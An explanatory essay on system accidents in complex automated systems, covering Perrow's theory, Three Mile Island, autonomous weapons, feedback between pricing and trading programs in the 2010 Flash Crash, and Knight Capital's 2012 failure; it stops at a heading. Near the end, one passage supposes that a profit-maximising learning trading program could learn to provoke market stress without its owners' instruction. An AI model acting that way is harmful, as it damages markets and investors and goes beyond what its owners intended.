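# Unexpected side effects of complex automated systems, and how to anticipate them

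## What makes an accident in a complex system hard to foresee

A system accident, or normal accident, is one caused by several small failures interacting in a way nobody foresaw. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant and set it out at length in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Researchers have since applied it to aircraft, chemical plants, hospitals and financial systems. In 2016 two policy papers applied it to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human approval. The puzzle in all this work is how a system can do something nobody expected even when engineers have checked every part and found each one sound.

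Perrow's explanation starts from the premise that nothing people build is perfect. *Accidents, Normal*, his encyclopedia article summarising the theory, lists what can go wrong: the design, the equipment, the procedures, the operators, the supplies and the environment. Designers know this, so they add backups, buffers and alarms. But they can only build safeguards against failures that somebody has imagined. Two trivial faults at once may combine into a condition that no one imagined, and the safeguards may then do nothing or make matters worse.

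More checking cannot rule out these accidents, because a large plant has too many combinations of parts to test. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves form 499,500 pairs, and testing one pair every minute, day and night, would take almost a year. They also form about 166 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations are harmless, but nobody can tell beforehand which ones are harmful.

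### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Perrow used two variables to explain why only some systems are prone to such accidents. One is interactive complexity, which means that a system's parts can affect one another along hidden or unplanned paths. A system can have many parts without being complex in this sense. An assembly line may have thousands, but a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and Perrow calls such a system linear. A chemical plant, by contrast, may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can travel backwards through the process. Other marks of complexity are parts that sit close together, feedback loops, controls that serve several purposes, and instruments that measure indirectly. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary on a US government website about patient safety, calls a system complex when no single operator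 can immediately foresee the consequences of a given action.

In a tightly coupled system, there is no slack between parts, so a failure in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. The steps of the process cannot be delayed or reordered, and only one method achieves the goal. The only spare capacity is what designers built in. In a loosely coupled system, people can improvise.

Complexity keeps people from understanding what is happening, and tight coupling leaves them little time to find out. Perrow combined the two when he described interactions that are "not only unexpected, but incomprehensible for some critical period of time". His 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* still described parts as "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though the phrases meant the same thing. He later separated the two properties, which let him draw a four-quadrant chart of complexity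 and coupling.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

Perrow expected system accidents in systems like nuclear plants, where parts interact in unexpected ways and operators cannot keep a failure in one part from spreading to others. When part of a dam gives way, engineers understand what is happening but cannot isolate the failure, so other parts follow. A university has many unexpected interactions, but few do harm because a dean can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. On an assembly line, interactions are predictable and failures can be isolated.

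Perrow placed each system on the chart by judgement, and neither axis has units, so the chart ranks systems rather than measuring them. Their positions can also change. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes were technically feasible, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow thought that most dangerous systems become safer in this way over time, but that those which remain both complex and tightly coupled are awkward to manage. Tight coupling calls for central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time for discussion. But only the people next to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so complexity calls for local control.

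### Three Mile Island

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was a pressurised water reactor, which has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit runs through the reactor core at high pressure and carries heat to the steam generators. The heat boils water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drives a turbine. The fuel keeps giving off heat after the nuclear reaction stops, so the core needs cooling long after a shutdown.

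The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed the morning of 28 March 1979 almost second by second. The trouble probably began in a machine that cleans the water of the secondary circuit. A *Book Review* written for a university course summarises Perrow's account, in which perhaps a cup of water leaked from the machine's seals. The Commission traced the leak to a faulty valve. Either way, water got into the compressed-air system that works the machine's valves, which seem to have closed in response. At 4:00:36 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators began to stop.

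The safety system shut down the turbine within two seconds. Heat was leaving the primary circuit more slowly, so its pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to let out steam and water. This valve sits on top of the pressuriser, a partly steam-filled tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. Eight seconds in, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. So far the plant had responded as its designers intended.

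Emergency pumps had meanwhile started up to supply the steam generators, but a closed valve blocked each of the two lines. Fourteen seconds into the accident, an operator saw that the pumps were running but did not see the two lights showing that the valves were shut. A yellow maintenance tag, the detail people remember about Three Mile Island, covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Eight minutes passed before the crew discovered that the valves were closed and opened them. The Commission never established who had closed them, but the crew that tested the pumps two days earlier may have forgotten to reopen them. It concluded that the eight minutes had no significant effect on the outcome, except that they distracted the operators from the fault that did affect it.

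That fault was in the relief valve, which should have closed after 13 seconds but stuck open. A light on the control panel indicated that the power holding the valve open had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. The light was working, but it showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position. According to Perrow, the same valve had failed once before, when the control room had no easy way to tell whether it was open, and the light was added as a cheap remedy. This is a small example of his more general argument in *Normal Accidents* that precautions add to complexity and may create new kinds of accident.

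For 2 hours and 22 minutes the reactor lost coolant through the open valve. About 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the total, escaped in the first 100 minutes. Two minutes into the accident, high-pressure pumps automatically began adding about 1,000 gallons a minute, which would have been enough to save the core. The operators switched one pump off and cut the other to under 100 gallons a minute because the water level in the pressuriser was rising. Their training had taught them that a rising level meant plenty of water, and that filling the system completely could damage it. But the level was rising because the core was running short of water, which was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the pressuriser. No instrument measured the water in the core directly.

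There were other clues, including the temperature in the drain pipe below the relief valve. One emergency procedure listed 200°F there as a sign that the valve was open, and the shift supervisor recalled readings of around 230°F. But some valve had been leaking slightly into that pipe for weeks, so he was used to readings just under 200°F and attributed the excess to leftover heat. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and one operator, Craig Faust, later told the Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Somebody finally closed a backup valve at 6:22. Perrow credits a person who had just arrived with the idea, but the Commission heard conflicting testimony and left the question open. The containment building held, but by Perrow's account over half of the core melted.

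Four of these steps illustrate complexity. Water in an air line stopped the pumps. A tag on one switch hid the light for another. An old leak made the symptom of a new one look ordinary, and steam in the reactor raised the level in a different tank. In each case one part affected another, or what people could see of it, outside the planned sequence of operations.

The timings show how tightly the parts were coupled. The turbine shut down two seconds after the pumps, the control rods dropped six seconds later, and the steam generators had boiled dry by one minute and 45 seconds into the accident. Perrow says that steam generators in reactors from this manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, typically boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two competing designs. The operators also had to decide what to do with the high-pressure pumps before they could know what kind of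 leak they had.

The operators took 2 hours and 22 minutes to close the backup valve, though they could have closed it at any time. The Commission judged that the accident would have remained a minor inconvenience if they had closed it early, or had just left the high-pressure pumps alone. The plant had some slack, but its operators could not use it because they did not know what they were trying to fix. This makes Three Mile Island better evidence for the danger of complexity than for that of coupling. In September 1977 the same type of relief valve had stuck open at another Babcock & Wilcox reactor, Davis-Besse in Ohio, and the operators there had made the same mistake with the pumps. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes and nothing serious followed. But Davis-Besse was running at 9 per cent power and Three Mile Island at 97, so it is unclear how much the operators' quicker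 understanding helped and how much the cooler core did.

Davis-Besse also counts against Perrow because it suggests that people could have foreseen the accident. The Commission found that the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the US regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had disregarded several warnings. After Davis-Besse, engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had written a memo urging clearer instructions, but it stalled inside the company. Caryle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, had described the dynamics of the accident in a report that reached the manufacturer eleven months before it happened. Perrow accepts this but argues that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and people could pick out the one that mattered only in hindsight. His argument is persuasive for the men in the control room, but less so for a manufacturer whose own staff had identified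 this exact mistake. He does have one good reply. The new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant some months later, and the experts revised them back towards the old ones, so even people who had recognised the warning did not yet know the remedy.

### Failures of parts and behaviour of wholes

In a component failure accident, one part breaks, or several break in an expected order, and this causes harm in a way people understand. Dam collapses are usually accidents of this type. Perrow considered them preventable and vastly more common than system accidents. In a system accident, the trigger hardly matters. Each of the faults at Three Mile Island would have been easy to handle alone, and Perrow notes that three of the four he counts had happened before.

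Emergent behaviour is behaviour of a whole system that none of its parts shows alone. It can be harmless, and it can occur when nothing is broken. The rising level in the pressuriser is a modest example. The tank and its gauge were both working, and the misleading rise came from the way water and steam moved through the whole circuit. More reliable parts prevent component failures and also make system accidents rarer, because there are fewer small faults to combine. But they don't prevent harmful behaviour that arises from interactions among working parts.

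### From power plants to weapons

Whether people can correct a machine in time depends partly on what it does before they intervene. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, distinguishes three arrangements. In semi-autonomous operation, the machine performs a task, then waits for a person's approval before continuing. In supervised operation, it continues unless a person stops it. In fully autonomous operation, nobody can observe it and intervene in time. Even a machine as simple as a household thermostat, Scharre's example, operates this way while the owner is away, because the owner won't discover a failure until coming home.

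In Perrow's terms, the pause for approval is slack, and removing it tightly couples the machine's decision to its effect. Scharre used this reasoning to apply Perrow's theory to weapons. He also doubted that supervision could replace the pause. The crew at Three Mile Island could intervene at any moment, but for more than two hours they did not know which intervention was right. A soldier supervising a weapon he does not understand could be in the same position, except that the weapon may keep firing in the meantime. Scharre calls the harm it could do before somebody corrects it "damage potential".

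The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) made a similar case the same year. Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva for several years, and had mostly asked who would be responsible for an unlawful attack. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) urged them to consider accidents too, including those for which no one is clearly to blame. The two papers are not independent. Scharre attended the expert meeting that UNIDIR convened in April 2016, as did John Borrie, whom Scharre thanks in his report. Borrie had given a talk on catastrophic accidents in complex systems at a UNIDIR event in 2014.

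Both papers rest on the premise that autonomous weapons would be highly complex and very tightly coupled. Neither could demonstrate this in 2016 because, according to Scharre, such weapons generally did not exist. UNIDIR considered the premise likely, but some autonomous weapons may not fit it. Scharre allows that the risks of an extremely simple one may be manageable if its operators use it only in limited, controlled settings. On Perrow's chart, such a weapon would be closer to the dam than to the reactor.

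The accidents cited as support are also not equally good evidence. Scharre describes the relief valve's light at Three Mile Island as malfunctioning, which makes the accident look more like a series of broken parts than it was. He also cites the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, and UNIDIR cites the shuttles along with Chernobyl and the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Perrow did not count Challenger or Chernobyl as system accidents. He thought that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in both, and that both were clearly avoidable. These two accidents show that hazardous technology can fail even when experts run it, but they are poor evidence that such failures are inevitable.

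### The claim of inevitability

Perrow claimed that accidents must happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called these accidents "normal," meaning that they are inherent in the system, however rare, and compared them to mortality: "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." Scharre writes that accidents in these systems may be unlikely but are inevitable over a long enough time. This version is hard to dispute but rather empty, because any event whose yearly chance stays above some fixed minimum becomes nearly certain over enough years.

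Suppose a hundred plants each run for forty years. If a serious accident happens once in a thousand plant-years, the chance of at least one is about 98 per cent. That chance falls to 33 per cent if the rate is once in ten thousand plant-years, and to 0.4 per cent if it is once in a million. All three rates make an accident inevitable in Scharre's sense, but no regulator would treat them alike. Researchers need to test whether careful design and management can make the rate low enough, or whether complexity sets a minimum rate that no effort can reduce. Perrow believed there was such a minimum. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a ‘Normal Accident’?*, contrasted Perrow's technological explanation with an alternative one, and *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a paper on systems safety, calls Perrow's theory "unnecessarily pessimistic".

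Evidence on this point is hard to gather because a decade without accidents is consistent with either view, and Scharre adds that nobody can accurately predict the rate of such accidents. However, Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents in the United States before Three Mile Island, and in 1981 he expected about sixteen more in the next five years of operation. Anyone can check that forecast against the record, but the result depends a good deal on what they count as a near accident.

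## How trading programs drive one another: the Flash Crash of 2010

At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, but programs that set prices or trade can cause harm together even when each one works as its owner intended. The simplest recorded case involved only two programs.

### Two booksellers and a textbook

In April 2011 two sellers on Amazon were offering new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook by Peter Lawrence. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the listings and worked out the pricing rules, which he described in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's.

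Each rule is sensible alone. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than any other seller. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one from profnath if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath did. If the other seller had been a person who kept a fixed price of $100, profnath would have stayed at $99.83, or bordeebook at $127.06.

With both programs running, each full round multiplied the price by both numbers:

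0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

The price therefore rose by about 26.8 per cent a round, so after *n* rounds it was 1.2684ⁿ times the starting price, which grows without limit as *n* increases. If the product of the two sellers' multipliers had been below 1, both prices would have shrunk towards zero. Because profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17 per cent, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17 per cent would have sent the prices upwards.

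Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives bordeebook's first observed price as $2,198,177.95. Applying the two pricing rules twice brings it to within a dollar of the $3,536,675.57 that Eisen saw the next day, and eight more rounds bring it to within about $50 of the peak, $23,698,655.93, on 18 April. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The same rules would have taken about 51 rounds to bring the price back to its peak, or seven weeks at one round a day.

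Neither program had an upper limit on its price, which Eisen called a missing "sanity check". The mistake did little harm because buyers could decline and the owners had weeks to notice it. Programs on a financial exchange, by contrast, respond to one another in thousandths of a second, and their trades are binding.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in a contract called the E-mini, which lets people bet on, or insure against, movements in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. One contract was worth $50 times the index, or a little over $50,000 at the time. It trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's electronic platform. Buyers and sellers leave offers there at stated prices, and these offers form the order book. A large sale uses up the highest offers to buy, then lower ones, so the price falls furthest when few offers are waiting. Traders call a market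 liquid when it can absorb large orders without much change in price.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the crash together. Their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), gives the sequence below, in Eastern time.

**Before 2:32 p.m.** Share prices had been falling because of the European debt crisis. By 2:30 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was down about 2.5 per cent. Offers to buy E-minis had also fallen, from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

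At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company, which officials later identified as Waddell & Reed, started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to protect the shares it owned against further falls. It set its selling program to target 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The company had made one other sale at least as large in the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and programs that factored in price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about 20 minutes for all 75,000 this time.

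The 9 per cent rule was meant to keep the seller inconspicuous, since heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy. But the rule counted every trade, including those between fast traders reselling contracts the program had just sold. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identified the resulting loop, in which selling raised the volume and the higher volume made the program sell faster. The booksellers' arithmetic applies here too. Suppose each contract the program sold led to *m* contracts of trading within the minute, counting the original sale. The program would then sell 0.09 × *m* contracts in the next minute for each one it had sold, so its sales would keep growing once *m* passed about 11. It is hard to tell whether *m* ever got that high, because many other people were trading heavily for their own reasons. Between 2:30 and 3:00, E-mini volume was ten times its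 average, according to CFTC figures reported by the futures trade body FIA.

The first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell at great speed and rarely hold much for long. They had accumulated about 3,300 contracts, and between 2:41 and 2:44 they hurriedly sold about 2,000 of them. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total volume, and the E-mini fell by about 3 per cent.

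Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheap E-minis and selling either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. SPY also fell by about 3 per cent.

From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the joint report calls a "hot-potato" effect. They traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Offers to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level, but the market still looked very busy to a program that measured volume. The price fell another 1.7 per cent to its low of 1,056.

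Most of that last drop, 12.75 points, happened in about 500 milliseconds on the sale of 1,100 contracts, CME Group told regulators. The final 6 points took 5 milliseconds and came from stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price reaches a certain level.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's software halted trading in the E-mini for five seconds to prevent further stop orders from setting one another off. Traders could still place, change and cancel orders, but no sales went through. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, more buyers had come forward, and the price steadied and then rose by more than 40 points.

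Between 2:45 and 3:00, the stock market got worse. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that people could investigate. Those people wondered whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not heard about. Some offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew altogether. Others went back to trading by hand and could follow only some of their usual shares. A pause protects the firm that makes it, but because many firms paused together, there were few firms left to trade with.

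Orders to sell at whatever price was available kept arriving, many of them stop orders from small investors. In some shares the only remaining bids were "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Other shares sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities, all at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40. But over 98 per cent of the shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their 2:40 price. By about 3:00 most prices had returned to normal, and the main indices ended the day down about 3 per cent.

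### The selling program

The joint report attributes the crash to a large order placed without regard to price in a nervous market with few buyers. It doesn't blame Waddell & Reed alone. In *Crash Cart*, his statement as a CFTC commissioner, Bart Chilton (2010) wrote that "there was no one culprit".

CME Group (2010) defended the seller in its response to the report. The 75,000 contracts made up 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the company was selling, and CME considered the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. CME had an interest in this conclusion because it owned the exchange. Its percentages also have the same weakness as the program, because they compare the order with the total volume rather than with the number of people who wanted to buy and keep the contracts, which is what mattered.

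By that measure, the order was very large. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who wanted to change their holdings, and didn't plan to reverse the trade right away, sold more than 80,000 contracts net, while others like them bought only about 50,000. The selling program accounted for about 35,000 of the contracts sold. Without it, sales and purchases would have been roughly balanced if everyone else had acted the same.

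But the program went on selling during the recovery. It sold its last 40,000 or so contracts between 2:45 and about 2:51, while prices were rising quickly. That is roughly 6,700 contracts a minute, compared with 2,700 during the fall. Selling 2,700 a minute cannot have been enough to cause a crash, because the market absorbed more than twice as much a few minutes later. The order explains the selling pressure, but not why buyers disappeared at 2:45 and came back within a minute.

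Researchers have also disagreed about how the program sold. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that the program only left offers for others to accept. Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained Waddell & Reed's trading data, found that half of its orders were offers of this kind and the other half were meant to execute immediately.

### The high-frequency traders

For *The Flash Crash* (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records showing which accounts bought and sold in every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. They identified intermediaries as accounts that, over the first three days, never built up large positions and whose holdings kept returning to a similar level. They called the most active of these High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers. Then they compared each group's buying and selling with the price, second by second.

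The High Frequency Traders tended to buy while the price was rising and sell while it was falling. The Market Makers did the reverse, which is how intermediaries traditionally steady a price. On 6 May the relationship between price and holdings changed for the Market Makers but not for the High Frequency Traders. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts over the four days, so they could not have absorbed an order of 75,000 for long.

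It is therefore hard to argue that the fast traders' programs malfunctioned that afternoon. But programs can cause harm without changing their behavior, as the booksellers' fixed multipliers did. Selling into a falling price has little effect while slower investors are waiting to buy, but a much larger effect once those investors have left.

Kirilenko and colleagues put less emphasis on blaming high-frequency traders in successive versions of their paper. In 2011 they wrote that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. By 2014 they wrote that the traders had contributed by "demanding immediacy", which means taking the available offers before slower participants could. The published abstract reports only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. The paper is not independent support for the regulators' account, because Kirilenko and colleagues had all worked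 for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators based part of the narrative in their joint report on the paper's first draft.

The records cover completed trades in one market, so they cannot show why investors with money to spend held back. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) used a simulation to study that question in *The Flash Crash*, a working paper with the same main title. One agent in the simulation represents ordinary traders and buys, sells or places offers at random. Two others represent high-frequency traders. If the price has fallen by at least two steps over the last two turns, a high-frequency agent sells to every buyer at the best price, then offers to buy again one step lower. It does the opposite when the price rises. A run counts as a crash if the price rises or falls by more than 5 per cent within about a minute. Aldrich and colleagues ran the model 100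 times at each setting, then repeated the runs with the ordinary traders more likely to sell, to imitate Waddell & Reed's order.

| Turns taken by ordinary traders | Runs that crashed, balanced orders | Runs that crashed, extra selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 20% | 72% | 85% |
| 1% | 97% | 99% |

The extra selling makes a crash more likely at every level in the table. The departure of ordinary traders matters much more. When their share of the turns drops from 80 to 50 per cent, the proportion of runs that crash rises from zero to about half. This fits how the real market absorbed the second half of Waddell & Reed's order. But Aldrich and colleagues wrote the price-chasing rule themselves and do not claim that real firms use it. Their model shows that these conditions can produce a crash without any news, but not that they did so on 6 May.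 It also assumes that ordinary traders leave, without explaining why.

### Toxic order flow

Another explanation focuses on why liquidity providers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, might leave the market. A firm that offers to buy from anyone loses money when the sellers know something it doesn't. Economists call a stream of orders toxic when this risk is high. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) measured toxicity by comparing the imbalance between buying and selling with total volume. They reported that their measure, VPIN, had been rising for hours and even days before the collapse, and suggested that the crash might have been avoided if liquidity providers had stayed in the market. They proposed a contract based on VPIN that would let these firms manage the risk.

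If this is right, the crash was partly predictable. Andersen and Bondarenko tested the measure in *VPIN and the Flash Crash* and found that it predicted short-term price swings poorly and reached its record high after the crash. They argued that what predictive power it had came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder also titled *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, that their critics had tested a method they did not advocate.

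The timing matters most, because a measure that peaks after the crash may only reflect the turmoil. The general idea that buyers withdraw when they fear sellers know more than they do doesn't depend on VPIN, and it gives a reason for the withdrawal, which the selling program alone does not. But the share-trading firms that regulators interviewed described other worries, chiefly bad data, cancelled trades and some unknown disaster. They withdrew because they did not know what was going on, which could happen even if the sellers had no special knowledge.

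### Navinder Sarao

In 2015, the US Department of Justice and the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, of contributing to the crash. They alleged that he was spoofing, which means giving a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to the criminal complaint, his program most often placed 600 contracts for sale at each of four prices some distance above the market, or 2,400 in all. An expert for the government argued that such imbalances between buy and sell orders affect later prices.

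Aldrich and colleagues tested that claim using the full order book for 34 days, recorded to the millisecond. Offers to sell had piled up at distant prices in the hour before the crash, as one would expect if Sarao was spoofing. But by their estimate, adding 2,400 contracts at those four levels lowered the price by at most 0.000135 per cent over the next five seconds. The market fell by about 5 per cent, some 37,000 times as much. They also estimated a tiny effect with a second method, which followed it for two minutes. The statistical link weakened when they left out 6 May, which suggests that Sarao may simply have been busy on a day when prices fell for other reasons.

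These estimates are averages over mostly ordinary days, so they are a weaker guide to a market in which offers to buy only about 1,050 contracts remained. Aldrich and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a more indirect effect, in which other firms' programs detected the distant orders and slower traders left as a result. Even then, they argue, nobody, including Sarao, could have foreseen a crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, but his plea did not establish how much his orders contributed to the crash. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

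### Why prices recovered

Most accounts credit the recovery to the five-second halt. CME Group says the pause let participants supply the liquidity that led to the rally, but CME operated the halt, so it is not a neutral source. Aldrich and colleagues, however, noticed that about 18 per cent of the trading in SPY that day took place away from the public exchanges, and that at about 2:42:45 some of those trades began to appear late in the public price feed, mixed in with current ones. Anyone who relied on the feed would have seen the price of SPY jump rapidly between two levels. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late trades began to carry a label marking them as delayed, and prices began to recover right afterwards.

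If firms stopped trading because the data made no sense, that would explain why they left and why they came back, and it fits what they told the regulators. But the labels appeared shortly after the halt, so the two explanations are hard to separate, and the delays may have been only a symptom of frantic trading. Aldrich and colleagues call their own evidence "preliminary and tenuous". They also looked at 9 August 2011, when markets were under similar strain and the exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices did not collapse then, so heavy message traffic alone cannot explain the crash.

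### Later crashes and the arrival of AI

After the Flash Crash, the SEC introduced circuit breakers for individual shares, which automatically halt trading when a price moves too far. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared equivalent, and on 10 October 2025 they had a much larger cascade. Many of their customers trade with borrowed money. Someone who puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent, so the exchange's software sells the position before that point. The sale lowers the price slightly, which may cause the software to sell other customers' positions too. If each dollar of forced sales triggers more than a dollar of further forced sales, the selling grows with each round, as the textbook's price did.

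That Friday, President Trump announced an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell from above $120,000 to below $105,000, and within 24 hours exchanges had closed more than $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data company CoinGlass. The company thought the true figure was higher, because the largest exchange, Binance, reports only some of its forced sales. The total is the size of the positions, so customers' losses were smaller.

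Binance had a further problem because it accepted as collateral a token called USDe, which is supposed to be worth a dollar, and valued it by the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere, and customers lost positions as a result. The company later paid about $283 million in compensation for this and similar failures. Unlike the Flash Crash, this crash began with real news, whose effect the programs amplified, and bitcoin did not regain its earlier price within minutes.

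Simple, fixed rules drove both events, and anyone who had read those rules could have understood what the programs did. But trading firms increasingly use programs that learn their own rules from data. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 found that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Faster turnover could mean faster selling in a crisis, particularly if many funds learn from the same data and reach the same conclusion at the same time.

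A program that learns to maximise profit might also discover that it earns more during market stress, and then trade in ways that make stress more likely, without any instruction from its owners. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee described this as a risk to monitor in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025), but reported no case of it. To identify one, investigators would have to distinguish a program that provokes a crash from one that merely trades well during it. This may be hard, because investigators of the 2010 crash could not agree on the role of a program whose rule could be written in one line.

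## Dormant faults, and one fault copied across many machines

The programs behind the Flash Crash belonged to many firms that could not see each other's rules, whereas the fault that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 lay entirely inside the company. Knight, a New Jersey broker, accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Part of the code responsible for the loss had sat unused on its servers for nine years.

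Engineers call a fault dormant, or latent, if it has no effect until a particular condition triggers it. Ordinary use does not reveal it, so years of trouble-free running are weak evidence that a system has no dormant faults.

### Knight Capital

Knight used a program called SMARS to split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them to exchanges. For a parent order to buy 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders of 100, and it had to stop once those had bought 1,000 shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case against the firm, traces how one server lost the ability to stop sending child orders.

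In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg but left its code in place. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when a parent order was complete to an earlier point in the program. After that change, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if it was switched on. Knight did not retest it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, but it reused the yes-or-no flag on orders that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" would start the new code on servers that had it and Power Peg on any that did not. Knight's technicians installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, and one technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check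 the installation, and nobody noticed the mistake.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. The emails concerned a different group of orders but resulted from the same mistake. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not look at them when they arrived.

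After the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares Knight had already bought or sold. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to SMARS.

Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. They presumably suspected the most recent change, which is often a sensible guess. But without the new code, the flag on incoming orders started Power Peg on those servers too, so the fault spread from one server to all eight.

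In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The loss works out as follows:

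$460 million ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $10.2 million a minute

That is also about $2.2 million for each of the 212 orders. The per-minute figure is an average and only a rough guide to what each minute of confusion cost, since Knight realised the loss as it got rid of the shares.

Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders. The firm's main monitoring screen showed positions but not limits, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but the account also held shares from other sources, so they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from. As at Three Mile Island, they had a remedy available throughout, which was to disconnect SMARS from the market. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear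 guidance on when to do that.

The accident fits Perrow's description fairly well. Old code, a misplaced counter, a reused flag and a missed server did little or no harm separately, and foreseeing them together would have taken unusual imagination. But the SEC argued that a second check of the installation could have prevented the accident, and so could retesting Power Peg in 2005 or monitoring the emails. None of these precautions required foreseeing the combination. This is a better objection to Perrow than saying people should have predicted the accident, because it suggests that routine care can prevent combinations no one has thought of.

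The SEC's account calls for some caution because the agency was arguing that Knight had broken a rule on brokers' risk controls, and so concentrated on missing controls. Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013), slightly more than its average loss per minute, and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

### The arithmetic of shared faults

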